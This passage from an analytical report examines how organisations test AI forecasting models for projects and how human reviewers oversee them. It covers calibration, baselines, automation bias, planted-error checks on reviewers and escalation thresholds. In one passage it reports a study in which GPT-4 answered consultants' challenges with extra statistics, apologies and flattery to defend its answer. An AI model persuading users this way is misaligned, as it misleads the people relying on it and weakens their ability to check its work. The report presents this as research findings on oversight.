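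So the test doesn't show whether version 3 is better than the rule. The best single estimate is slightly in the model's favour, but that doesn't justify the extra work of running it. The model needs monthly data, an owner and regular retesting, whereas the rule needs one look at the drawings. The programme office would do better to use the rule for now and go on testing the model.

A vendor could truthfully say that this model catches 75% of late projects, or that its error is about a sixth lower than the error of a forecast based on the average. A sponsor who hears either claim should ask how well the simple rule did.

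### Calibration

A well-calibrated model gives probabilities that match how often the event happens. For example, about 30% of the upgrades it scores at 30% finish late. Version 3 used four different scores across the 50 upgrades.

| Score | Upgrades | Late upgrades to expect | Late upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 30% | 15 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 7 |

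The three lower scores fit well. Of the ten upgrades scored at 90%, seven were late. If the model were perfectly calibrated, seven or fewer would be late about 7% of the time, so this is only a hint of overconfidence.

The overconfidence hardly matters for choosing which upgrades to review, because those ten are still the most likely to be late. It would matter if the sponsor used the score to decide how much money to reserve, since she would prepare for nine late stations and get seven. Good calibration is also not enough to make a model useful. The forecast of 40% for every upgrade was perfectly calibrated on this sample, but it didn't help the programme office choose between stations.

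Mirjalili and colleagues report that their network model was well calibrated. Its 90% ranges contained the true result more than 89% of the time, close to the intended 90%. But they didn't test it on live projects, which can go wrong in ways that test data don't include.

### Published tests on real projects

Hong Kong's Development Bureau has used a warning system for public works since October 2018, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's page *Recent Consultancy Projects*. The system compares each project's spending over time with the pattern of completed projects. A red flag means that spending is in the most extreme 5% at either end. APM's *Artificial Intelligence* describes work on the system by the bureau and the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, using records that cover 2,700 years of construction in total. The system correctly forecast red-flag overspends 69% of the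 time, compared with 3% for random flags. APM does not make clear whether 69% of the flags were right or the system caught 69% of the overspends.

Random flags are also a very weak baseline. In a comment below the article, Ian Heptinstall rightly asked how the system compared with earned value, a standard method that compares the value of completed work with the plan and the actual cost. He pointed out that the two use much the same data. The article has no figures that would answer his question. Oxford Global Projects' *AI in action* (2022) offers a more demanding comparison, in which the automated system was as accurate as the best human cost estimates, but the consultancy was assessing its own work.

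APM also reports that a later model forecast the cost of the whole portfolio to within 8%. Totals are easier to forecast than single projects because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one forecast is £2 million too high and another is £2 million too low, their total is right.

*Applying Random Forest Algorithms to Enhance Expenditure Predictions in Government Grants*, by Zwiller-Panicz, Novikova and colleagues, describes a Canadian model that forecasts spending on infrastructure grants, built and tested on real data from 2003 to 2024. Its yearly totals were about 95% and 99% accurate for two past years, but it explained only 36% of the variation in spending, and the department found it less accurate for individual projects. It works best for programmes with at least 30 active projects.

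The team rejected an earlier version that had appeared to explain 93% of the variation. They considered it overfitted, meaning that it had learned the quirks of its data and would do worse on anything new. Another version had a lower average error than the one they chose, but they preferred theirs partly because its forecasts were closest to the department's existing ones. That probably made it easier for finance staff to accept, but closeness to an old forecast isn't evidence of accuracy. The clearest measured benefit was that forecasting took one month instead of three. The department planned to check the model against actual spending in April 2025 and April 2026.

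In Britain, Network Rail (2020) tested software from the start-up nPlan on two rail projects worth more than £3 billion. It announced that savings of up to £30 million "could have been achieved" on one of them. This hypothetical figure assumes that managers would have believed the software's warnings and responded effectively.

*Practical Implementation of AI-based risk management processes on construction megaprojects* (Phillips, Amratia and colleagues, 2024), whose authors all worked for nPlan, gives more detail on the accuracy of the company's AI. It compares the AI's forecasts of how long activities would take with two standard probability curves, using a score that extends the idea behind the Brier score to a whole range of possible durations. The AI scored 64, against 105 for one curve and 704 for the other, so its error was 39% or 91% lower, depending on the baseline. The paper describes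 the AI as at least twice as accurate as any version of the traditional method. That holds for the average error in duration, but on this score the AI's error was more than half that of the better curve.

Some studies predict a rating instead of a result. *Predicting World Bank project outcome ratings* (Geli, Kraay and Nobakht) used features known early in a project to predict how the bank's evaluators would eventually rate it. Its models did better than bank staff's self-assessments during the projects. Few studies of project forecasting include a human baseline like this. But *Minding the Gap* (Jordan, 2023) found that donors' ratings give only limited information about what projects contribute to development, so a model could forecast the ratings well and still be poor at identifying which projects do any good.

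The Inter-American Development Bank wants a similar system to identify operations that are unlikely to prove effective by the time they close. It would define effectiveness by completion reports and the evaluation office's checks, according to *Predicting and Explaining Development Effectiveness*, an entry in the Early Warning System, a public database of development projects. NISTA's tool of the same name, which is unrelated to the database, also predicts a rating, in this case whether a project will be rated red. NISTA reports that the tool has already proved helpful but gives no accuracy figure in its annual report.

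### Results that may not carry over

Khoshkonesh and colleagues describe their Texas study as a simulation in the title and as a nine-month case on a real project in the abstract, but either way it covers only one building. In the first week, the system forecast a 50% chance of finishing by day 120 and an 80% chance of finishing by day 125. The work finished on day 128. The median forecast didn't reach day 128 until week 13 of the 16 reported, when a site manager might have made the same forecast.

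*Identity-embedded graph neural networks* (2026) reports a larger gain. Accuracy in monitoring cost performance rose from about 82% to as much as 96% when the models were given the identity of each item in the project network. Identity is most useful when the same items were in the model's training data, so a manager with a new project should ask whether the test projects were also new to the model.

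The share of late projects in a test can also make a result look better than it will be in use. *Predicting construction project compliance with machine learning model* used Portuguese procurement data to forecast which projects would keep to budget. The best model reached 68.1% precision, so about two-thirds of its positive predictions were right. The researchers balanced their data by adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome. This can help in building a model, but if the artificial examples are also in the test, the precision no longer applies to the real mix of projects.

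The station model shows how much the mix of late and on-time projects matters. In its test, 60% of the flagged upgrades were late. Suppose the company used the model where only 10% of projects run late, and it still caught three-quarters of the late projects and wrongly flagged one in three of the others. Of 100 projects, it would flag about 38, and only about 20% of those would be late.

### What a figure of 92.5% leaves out

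Government Project Delivery, the UK civil service's project profession, announced the 92.5% figure for Assure Assist's lines of enquiry without giving the number of cases. If the tool got 37 out of 40 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 97%, but if it got 370 out of 400 right, the interval would be only about five percentage points wide.

The announcement also does not divide the errors into false alarms and omissions. Suppose a project has 20 problems that reviewers ought to ask about, and the tool suggests ten lines of enquiry, of which nine are appropriate. Its suggestions are 90% accurate, but it has missed 11 of the 20 problems. Omissions are probably more serious in an assurance review, because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a pointless question but may never think of a missing one.

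There is no comparison baseline either. A useful one would be a standard checklist or a second human reviewer working from the same documents. A tool that agrees with an experienced reviewer on 92.5% of the questions is remarkable if two such reviewers agree on only 80%, but mediocre if they agree on 98%. Even a simple baseline can be highly accurate. According to NISTA, 89% of major projects were amber or red for on-time delivery in 2023, so predicting "amber or red" for every project would have been 89% accurate.

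The UK government also reports that the tool halved review teams' preparation time. That is a benefit if the reviews stay as good, but another test would be needed to show this. The Cabinet Office's *IPA scout*, the page that holds the tool's code, encourages teams to evaluate the tool's performance before using it in assurance.

The government published more about Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations. UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports that in the tool's first live use, on more than 2,000 responses, Scottish Government experts also reviewed the responses by hand. The evaluation included an F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it found. A tool that missed 11 problems out of 20 would get a low F1 score.

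### Why a pass may not last

Even a good result applies only to projects like those in the test. PolyU reports that the warning system in Hong Kong needed a review partly because spending patterns differ between project types and contract forms. The station company's mix of upgrades has changed. About one in six of the older upgrades involved structural work, but half of the 50 newer ones did, which helps to explain why the share finished late rose from 30% to 40%. An analyst could test the model on each type separately, but with 25 upgrades in each group, the intervals would be even wider.

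A sample of finished projects also leaves out the ones that never finished. Suppose the regional teams started 58 upgrades in 2025 and the company cancelled eight of them because they were in trouble. The true share that went wrong is then 28 out of 58, or 48%, and the test cannot show whether the model would have flagged the worst eight. Real portfolios also lose projects before they finish. Of the 42 projects that left the UK government's major projects portfolio in the year to March 2026, NISTA reports that 26 had delivered their objectives, seven closed early and eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion.

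The remedy is to include every project that started in a given period and count cancellation as an outcome. Choosing projects by start date also avoids a bias towards quick ones. For example, most of the upgrades that began in 2026 and finished by October 2027 will be ones that went well.

Vendors change their products, too. Network Rail's 2020 announcement referred to data from more than 100,000 programmes. By 2023, nPlan was reporting on version 1.3 of its model, with a dataset of 539,569 project schedules, and a year later Phillips and colleagues cited an analysis of more than 740,000. Accuracy figures from 2020 may therefore be a poor guide to the current product. The model owner should rerun the control sample after each update, before anyone sees the new scores.

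A control sample becomes less reliable with repeated testing. If an analyst tries ten versions of a model on the same 50 upgrades and keeps the best, some of its apparent advantage will be luck. She can set aside a second group of projects and test only the chosen version on them. She should also ask whether the company has ever sent the vendor its old schedules, because the vendor may have used the control sample to build the product.

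The hardest problem is that a model can look wrong because people acted on its correct warnings. Suppose ten stations each have a true 70% risk of finishing late, and the model predicts this. Reviewers visit all ten and prevent delays at four of the seven that would have been late. Only three finish late, so the model's predictions look far too high even though they were right. If the analyst then rebuilds the model on those results, the new version will predict a fairly low risk for stations with the same warning signs, and next year's stations may not get the reviews that would have prevented delays.

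APM reports that in Hong Kong, heads of department reviewed amber projects, while the most senior works official chaired the meetings that dealt with red ones. The outcome of a flagged project therefore depends partly on the help it received after the flag, which could make a correct forecast look wrong. NISTA's tool could have the opposite bias. Sponsors normally rate their own projects, but NISTA publishes its own rating if it has recently supported the project or if there has been an independent review. If reviewers are stricter than sponsors, a flag could lead to a review and then to a red rating that makes the flag look correct.

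### Language models that may already know the result

A language model's training data may include the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose an analyst gives a model the 2015 business case for a famous railway project and asks whether the project will run late. The training data may include years of news reports about the delays. A test on finished projects could therefore make the model look like an excellent forecaster even if it is no use on new projects.

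*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, says the validity of a prediction test depends on whether the training data and the test sample overlap. Its example is using a bill's description to predict whether a house of Congress will pass it. If the training data includes the record of the vote, the model can reproduce the result without predicting it.

Deleting the project's name may not hide its identity, because the budget, route and dates can identify a large project. Projects whose outcomes became known only after the model's training data ended are safer to use. Small station upgrades with private records are also safer than famous projects. If the model can search the web, the analyst has to turn search off or limit it to pages from before the forecast date.

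Updates make the problem worse because each new model usually has more recent training data, so a control sample that was safe for last year's model may not be safe for this year's. Old results are also a poor guide to new models. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Cost and Duration in Software Engineering* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, after further training on software projects, beat some machine-learning methods but not the best. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so a team considering a current model has to run its own test.

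### Testing on live projects

In a silent run, the model scores live projects but nobody who makes decisions sees the scores. The station programme would keep choosing reviews by the simple rule. Each month the head of analysis would save version 3's scores in a dated file that the programme director and the reviewers can't open, and compare them with the results as stations finish. Later information can't leak into the scores, even with a language model, because the outcomes don't exist yet. The scores also can't affect which stations get help, but some stations will still get reviews for other reasons, so she needs to note which ones.

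A silent run is slow, and if the model is good, some stations will miss reviews that its scores would have prompted. These drawbacks are hard to avoid if version 3 hasn't yet outperformed a rule that takes a minute to apply.

Running two methods side by side is a weaker test if everyone can see both. Phillips and colleagues describe a UK rail programme that used nPlan's forecasts alongside traditional risk analysis for a year. At the end, the staff concluded that the AI method was easier to run, and the programme switched to it and later used it to support a bid for more than $1 billion of extra work. The paper does not report which method's forecasts were closer to the actual dates, although the programme could have checked this for any activity that finished during the year. *UK rail turns to artificial intelligence* (Jones, 2022) reports that the Transpennine Route Upgrade, a programme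 to improve the railway between York and Manchester, also planned to replace the traditional method with nPlan's after a ramp-up period.

A successful silent run shows only that the forecasts are good. The programme needs a comparison group to find out whether using them improves results. It could randomly divide the 48 stations that receive scores into two groups of 24 and give each group the same number of reviews. The programme office would choose reviews using the scores in one group and the simple rule in the other. The total number of reviews would not fall, and any lasting difference in lateness would be due to the scores or to chance.

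Without a comparison group, an improvement is hard to interpret. The Hong Kong Development Bureau (2025) reports that the average delay to its works fell by about a quarter in five years. The warning system was in use throughout, but the period began during the pandemic, so delays might have fallen without it. APM's figure of nearly €1.5 billion in annual savings from the bureau's AI tools has the same weakness.

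Two groups of 24 stations are far too small, however. If using the scores cut the share of late stations from 40% to 30%, an impressive gain, the company would need about 350 stations in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Several railways could pool their programmes to reach that number. A single programme could instead measure something that happens sooner and more often, such as how many serious problems reviewers find per visit. This is only a stand-in for finishing on time, but if reviewers find no more problems per visit at the stations the model picks than at those the simple rule picks, the model is unlikely to be reducing delays.

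## Whether reviewers catch a model's errors

A model that has passed every test will still give some wrong scores, and most organisations rely on a person to notice them. In the station programme, the use owner reviews the model's 48 scores each month before the programme director chooses which stations get an assurance review. Her job is different from that of the assurance reviewers, who visit the sites. People disagree about how many wrong scores someone in her position will catch, and how many correct ones she will change by mistake.

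### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means accepting wrong advice from a machine despite having information that shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, for example when nobody visits a troubled station because it scored 15%. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a false flag, such as a score of 70% for a healthy station.

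Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject good advice after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues studied it in 2015 with tasks such as predicting MBA students' performance from admissions data. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise this research as showing that some people still prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. A delay model is likely to provoke this reaction, because even a perfect one will give low scores to a few stations that finish late. A use owner who remembers two of those stations may stop trusting the other scores.

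Researchers disagree about whether people are more likely to trust a model's forecasts too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). De-Arteaga and colleagues found that work on algorithm aversion mostly concerned predictions about the future, while work on automation bias mostly concerned diagnosis. But most of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) that found automation bias also involved predictions. A programme should therefore watch for both.

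### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from a software fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, and later discovered that some scores had been calculated from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate what the scores should have been and compare them with the workers' decisions.

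The workers noticed many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. They also seem to have been right about which families needed attention, since more than half of the investigations of underscored cases led the county to provide services, compared with 15% for the other cases.

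Workers did less well when the score was too high. Cases scored as riskiest carried a label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers were more sceptical of mistaken labels, but they still investigated 57% of the cases labelled by mistake, compared with 66% of all labelled cases.

The study compares the displayed score with the one the model should have produced, and that score may also have been wrong about the family. The study also can't show why the workers did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could open the original records, where the family's history was correct, and that they had done the job before the tool was introduced. The use owner has the same two advantages if she can read the progress reports and has chosen reviews without using scores, but her successor may have only the access to reports.

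### When the model is better than the reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary).

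The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments shows both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

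Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find and read new studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, as of 26 October. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The team checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

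These findings support the argument for limiting overrides, at least where a test has shown that the model forecasts better than its reviewers. They don't settle whether to have a reviewer at all, because average accuracy counts all errors equally. A use owner who makes several small mistakes may still be worth having if they spot the one station whose contractor has gone bankrupt.

### Experts working with language models

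Experiments in medicine have planted errors in a model's advice to test whether doctors catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All were free to ignore the advice, and all had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Despite this training, the group given the errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

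Experienced reviewers catch more of a model's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

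Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model that cites its sources. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions, then saw the model's answers and citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones changed to wrong. The study's counts imply that doctors who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 87.5%, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

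Doctors were more likely to abandon a right answer when the system's citations seemed to support its wrong one. In 48 cases a doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, but the gap is very large. NISTA's Assure Assist also links its findings to pages in the project's documents, so a reviewer who opens a link should check that the page supports the finding and doesn't just look relevant.

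Other studies are more reassuring. In the 2025 survey of explainable AI, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also used experts in this way, and found a much weaker bias than the other six, many of which paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested for this bias in real consultations. Doctors who had received an AI-generated assessment wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

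### Evidence from project work

There is far less evidence from project teams. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) compared three ways of planning at one digital agency. Three teams of six built the same web page in three two-week sprints (short, fixed periods of work). The first team carried out a plan made entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second planned without AI. The third started from the AI's plan, checked its estimates and had to hold a session on the risks.

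The researchers measured what share of the risks that materialised were in each plan. The first plan included 36.4% of them (4 of 11), the second 78.6% (11 of 14) and the third 86.7% (13 of 15). In one case, the AI's plan did not mention that two pieces of software were incompatible, and the team spent 7.2 hours on repairs. The team that planned without AI had foreseen the problem and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it.

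Only one team used each method, so the differences could come from the teams rather than the methods. The researchers designed the third team's procedure after seeing how the first two had done, which gave it an advantage. Caraeni and colleagues call the statistical tests preliminary, since they rest on three sprints per team. The first team wasn't allowed to change the plan, so its result shows the effect of leaving people out of planning, not how often a reviewer would have caught the mistakes. The third team's procedure is still worth trying, because it required people to list risks that the AI had missed, which they couldn't do by simply agreeing with it.

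Aschenbrenner's *Artificial Intelligence in Technical Project Management* (2026) uses the critical incident technique to collect five project managers' detailed accounts of 26 incidents in fields such as cybersecurity and vehicle engineering. AI mostly helped with documents, analysis and preparing decisions, but some incidents involved inaccurate outputs or poor data. Aschenbrenner concludes that AI creates value only when people validate its work. Five managers' accounts can show that such errors happen, but not how often managers catch them or what happens when nobody checks.

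### Green's case against relying on review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. His first criticism is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. It is also odd to have staff judge an algorithm's predictions when organisations usually adopt one because it predicts better than their staff.

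His second criticism is that review can make a bad algorithm look acceptable. Officials who would never let a flawed model decide alone may approve it because a person makes the final decision, which Green calls "a false sense of security". The reviewer is then blamed for the algorithm's failures, while the vendor and senior officials get credit for its successes. He cites a Wisconsin case in which the state's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it can't change any decision.

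An experiment for the European Commission supports the first criticism. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that evidence supports the planned form of human review. The public would then review the document, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The proposal is for governments, but a project board could ask for the same justification. Version 3 of the station model would fail this step even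 with a careful use owner, because its test could not show that it was better than the simple rule.

Defenders of review answer that faults will keep appearing in models already approved. The errors in Allegheny County arose while the tool was in use, so a justification written beforehand would probably not have prevented them. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should make it easier for people to spot and correct mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says in a checklist that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs and implements it. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the conditions for oversight in the EDPS's earlier report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), include authority to override without fear of repercussions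 and access to the relevant information.

The two positions can be combined. Green is right that promising to have someone review a model's outputs doesn't justify adopting a model that has failed its tests. But once a good model is in use, a reviewer who can see the original records is a sensible protection against faults that nobody predicted. Green's demand for evidence applies to the review too, and some ways of organising it have much better evidence than others.

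### Changes to the review

One popular idea is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the output. Green cites earlier experiments in which this helped. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested it in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors who judged first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about nine points better.

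That trial doesn't support judging first, but it didn't test whether doctors catch errors. The AI alone scored close to 90%, and nobody had planted mistakes in its advice. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's opinion, which was meant to be independent, leaned towards the doctor's answer when the doctor had pasted it in. So a team that wants a second view from a language model should get the model's answer before telling it what anyone thinks.

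Showing reviewers explanations or confidence levels with an AI's output has had mixed results. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, but the studies differed in other ways that could account for this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

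Warnings about specific cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. For the station scores, a simple but untested version would be an amber mark beside every site where gas, water or power lines have to move, since the model is known to miss delays there.

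The trials with ChatGPT and the mammogram experiment all used planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but none compared people who expected planted errors with people who did not. A use owner who knows that two of this month's scores are false may plausibly read more carefully, but the evidence doesn't yet show that she will, or that the effect would last.

Using a second reviewer is also less well tested than its popularity suggests. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while the others became more cautious and their forecasts improved. This is encouraging for discussion between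 colleagues, but it covers one share in one month, and the optimistic forecasts would have done better if the price had soared. The participants also talked to peers instead of using ChatGPT, so the study did not test whether a second reviewer catches an AI's errors.

A model is a poor reviewer of its own answers. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a business case. The more they challenged its answer, the more its replies argued for that answer, first with extra statistics and then with apologies and flattery. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate models to criticise the output. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues is some evidence for using separate models.

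Giving reviewers more time may make their mistakes smaller but not less frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to drop a correct judgement 38 times, or about 7%, and to correct a wrong one 29 times. Under time pressure, they dropped correct judgements at the same rate, but their estimates were further from the truth. The study had too little data for firm statistical tests.

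Effort matters as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when each correction took extra work. Requiring a written reason only for departing from the forecast could therefore discourage corrections, because agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish. The programme office could reduce the problem by asking for a line of explanation either way.

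### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of a model's recommendations that people do not follow. Boards like to see it because it is easy to calculate, but it does not measure whether the overrides were right. A sudden change is still worth investigating, since the model may have started to fail or the reviewer may have run out of time.

How often reviewers override a model can be a misleading measure of whether they catch its errors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, there were 219 decisions in which the doctor and the system disagreed at first and one of them was right. The doctors rejected the system's answer in 92 of these, or 42%. They were right in 31 of the 92, but the system had the correct answer in the other 61, so about two-thirds of the overrides were mistakes.

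An override rate of zero is just as ambiguous. If the use owner changes none of the 48 scores for six months, the model may be good enough that she had no reason to, or she may have stopped reading them. Some guidance that Green examined treats constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automatic. But setting a target for overrides would be a mistake. If a model is right in 95 of 100 cases and the reviewer must override ten, at least five of her overrides will be wrong.

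Only outcomes or planted errors can show whether a reviewer leaves scores unchanged because the model is good or because she isn't checking them. Outcomes are the better test, but they take a year or more to arrive, and someone has to check them against the scores she left unchanged as well as those she changed. Otherwise, her omission errors (model errors she failed to correct) will go unnoticed.

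Planting errors is a quicker way to find out whether reviewers catch them. Each month the head of analysis could alter two scores in the use owner's copy and keep a sealed note of which ones. After the use owner finishes her review, the analyst restores the correct scores before the programme director sees the list. A careful reader must be able to detect the false scores. An example is a score of 15% for a station whose last three progress reports all describe slipping dates. A secret test would damage the use owner's trust in the analysts, so she should know that the office plants errors, though not when or where.

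The table shows how the results might look for four reviewers, each with ten planted errors.

| Real scores overridden | Planted errors caught | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 | The reviewer is reading carefully and has found little wrong with the model. |
| None | 1 of 10 | The reviewer is approving scores without checking them. |
| 20% | 9 of 10 | The reviewer is alert, but only outcomes can show whether the model is poor or she changes too much. |
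| 20% | 1 of 10 | The reviewer is changing scores for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. |

Ten planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches nine from one who catches one, but not to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If the use owner caught 18 of 24 over a year, her true rate could be from about 53% to 90%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, since an analyst has to think of them first. A use owner could catch every planted error and still miss the delays at sites where utility lines have to move, because the progress reports leave out the utility companies' timetable.

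## Where to set the thresholds for escalation

Even a careful use owner can't settle every case herself. She may not believe a score, or she may believe it but need more money to act on it than the programme director can approve. With an escalation threshold set in advance, she doesn't have to judge under time pressure whether to send such a case up. Each threshold should specify who is told about the case, how soon, and what stops in the meantime.

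### How projects escalate now

The UK government's project delivery standard recommends that every manager have tolerances for areas such as cost, schedule, quality, benefits and risk. A sponsor must also refer any decision above her delegated authority to a higher body, even when the work is going to plan.

PRINCE2, a project management method widely used in the UK, bases escalation on forecasts. According to PRINCE2 wiki's *Exception report*, a project manager writes an exception report as soon as a plan looks likely to exceed its tolerance and sends it to the project board with options and a recommendation. Oxford Brookes University's *Exception report* also calls for factual evidence of the problem and a summary of its impact. The board can then ask for a new plan, remove the cause, adjust the tolerance or take more time. If the forecast breach affects the whole project's tolerances,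 the board has to pass the matter to corporate or programme management, according to Project Management Basics' account of the method's 2009 edition.

Since a forecast is enough to trigger escalation, a team has to decide whether a model's forecast counts. Suppose a station project has a tolerance of four weeks, the model predicts a slip of six and the manager predicts three. If only the manager's figure counts, he doesn't have to report the slip. It would be safer to let either figure trigger a report and have him explain the difference to the board.

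In gate reviews, outside reviewers make the judgement instead. Under NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report*, they rate a project green, amber or red. A green project is ready for its next stage. An amber one can proceed with conditions, each with a deadline, and must report back to NISTA and the Treasury. A red project should not proceed until it has reduced its major issues to an acceptable level and someone has reconfirmed that it is viable. The report on a red project goes to the department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending, and to officials at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. A follow-up review takes place within 12 weeks.

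These reviews are mainly for central government's most complex and risky projects, and the Treasury often requires one before it gives formal approval. NISTA publishes the templates for anyone to use. A private rail company could copy the ratings, the PRINCE2 reports or both, but has no duty to use either.

### Cost limits fixed in US law

In 1982, the US Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which put escalation thresholds for the country's largest weapons programmes into law. *Cost growth definitions*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets the thresholds as increases in inflation-adjusted unit cost. One measure of unit cost is the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units.

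| Breach | Increase over the current baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Either increase counts as a breach. A programme manager with reasonable cause to suspect a breach must report it immediately. If the head of the military department confirms it, Congress must be notified within 45 days of the manager's report. If the breach came to light in a routine quarterly report, the 45 days run from the end of the quarter. *Unit cost reports*, in the U.S. Code, bars the department from committing funds to major contracts on the programme if it fails to send Congress the detailed report that should follow.

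After a critical breach, the defence secretary must end the programme unless he certifies in writing, within 60 days of that report's due date, that it should continue. He must confirm, among other things, that the programme is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do. A defence act in December 2025 removed his duty to consult a military requirements council first, but PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* shows that the presumption of termination remained. The 45-day notice requirement was also still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Unit Cost Reports*.

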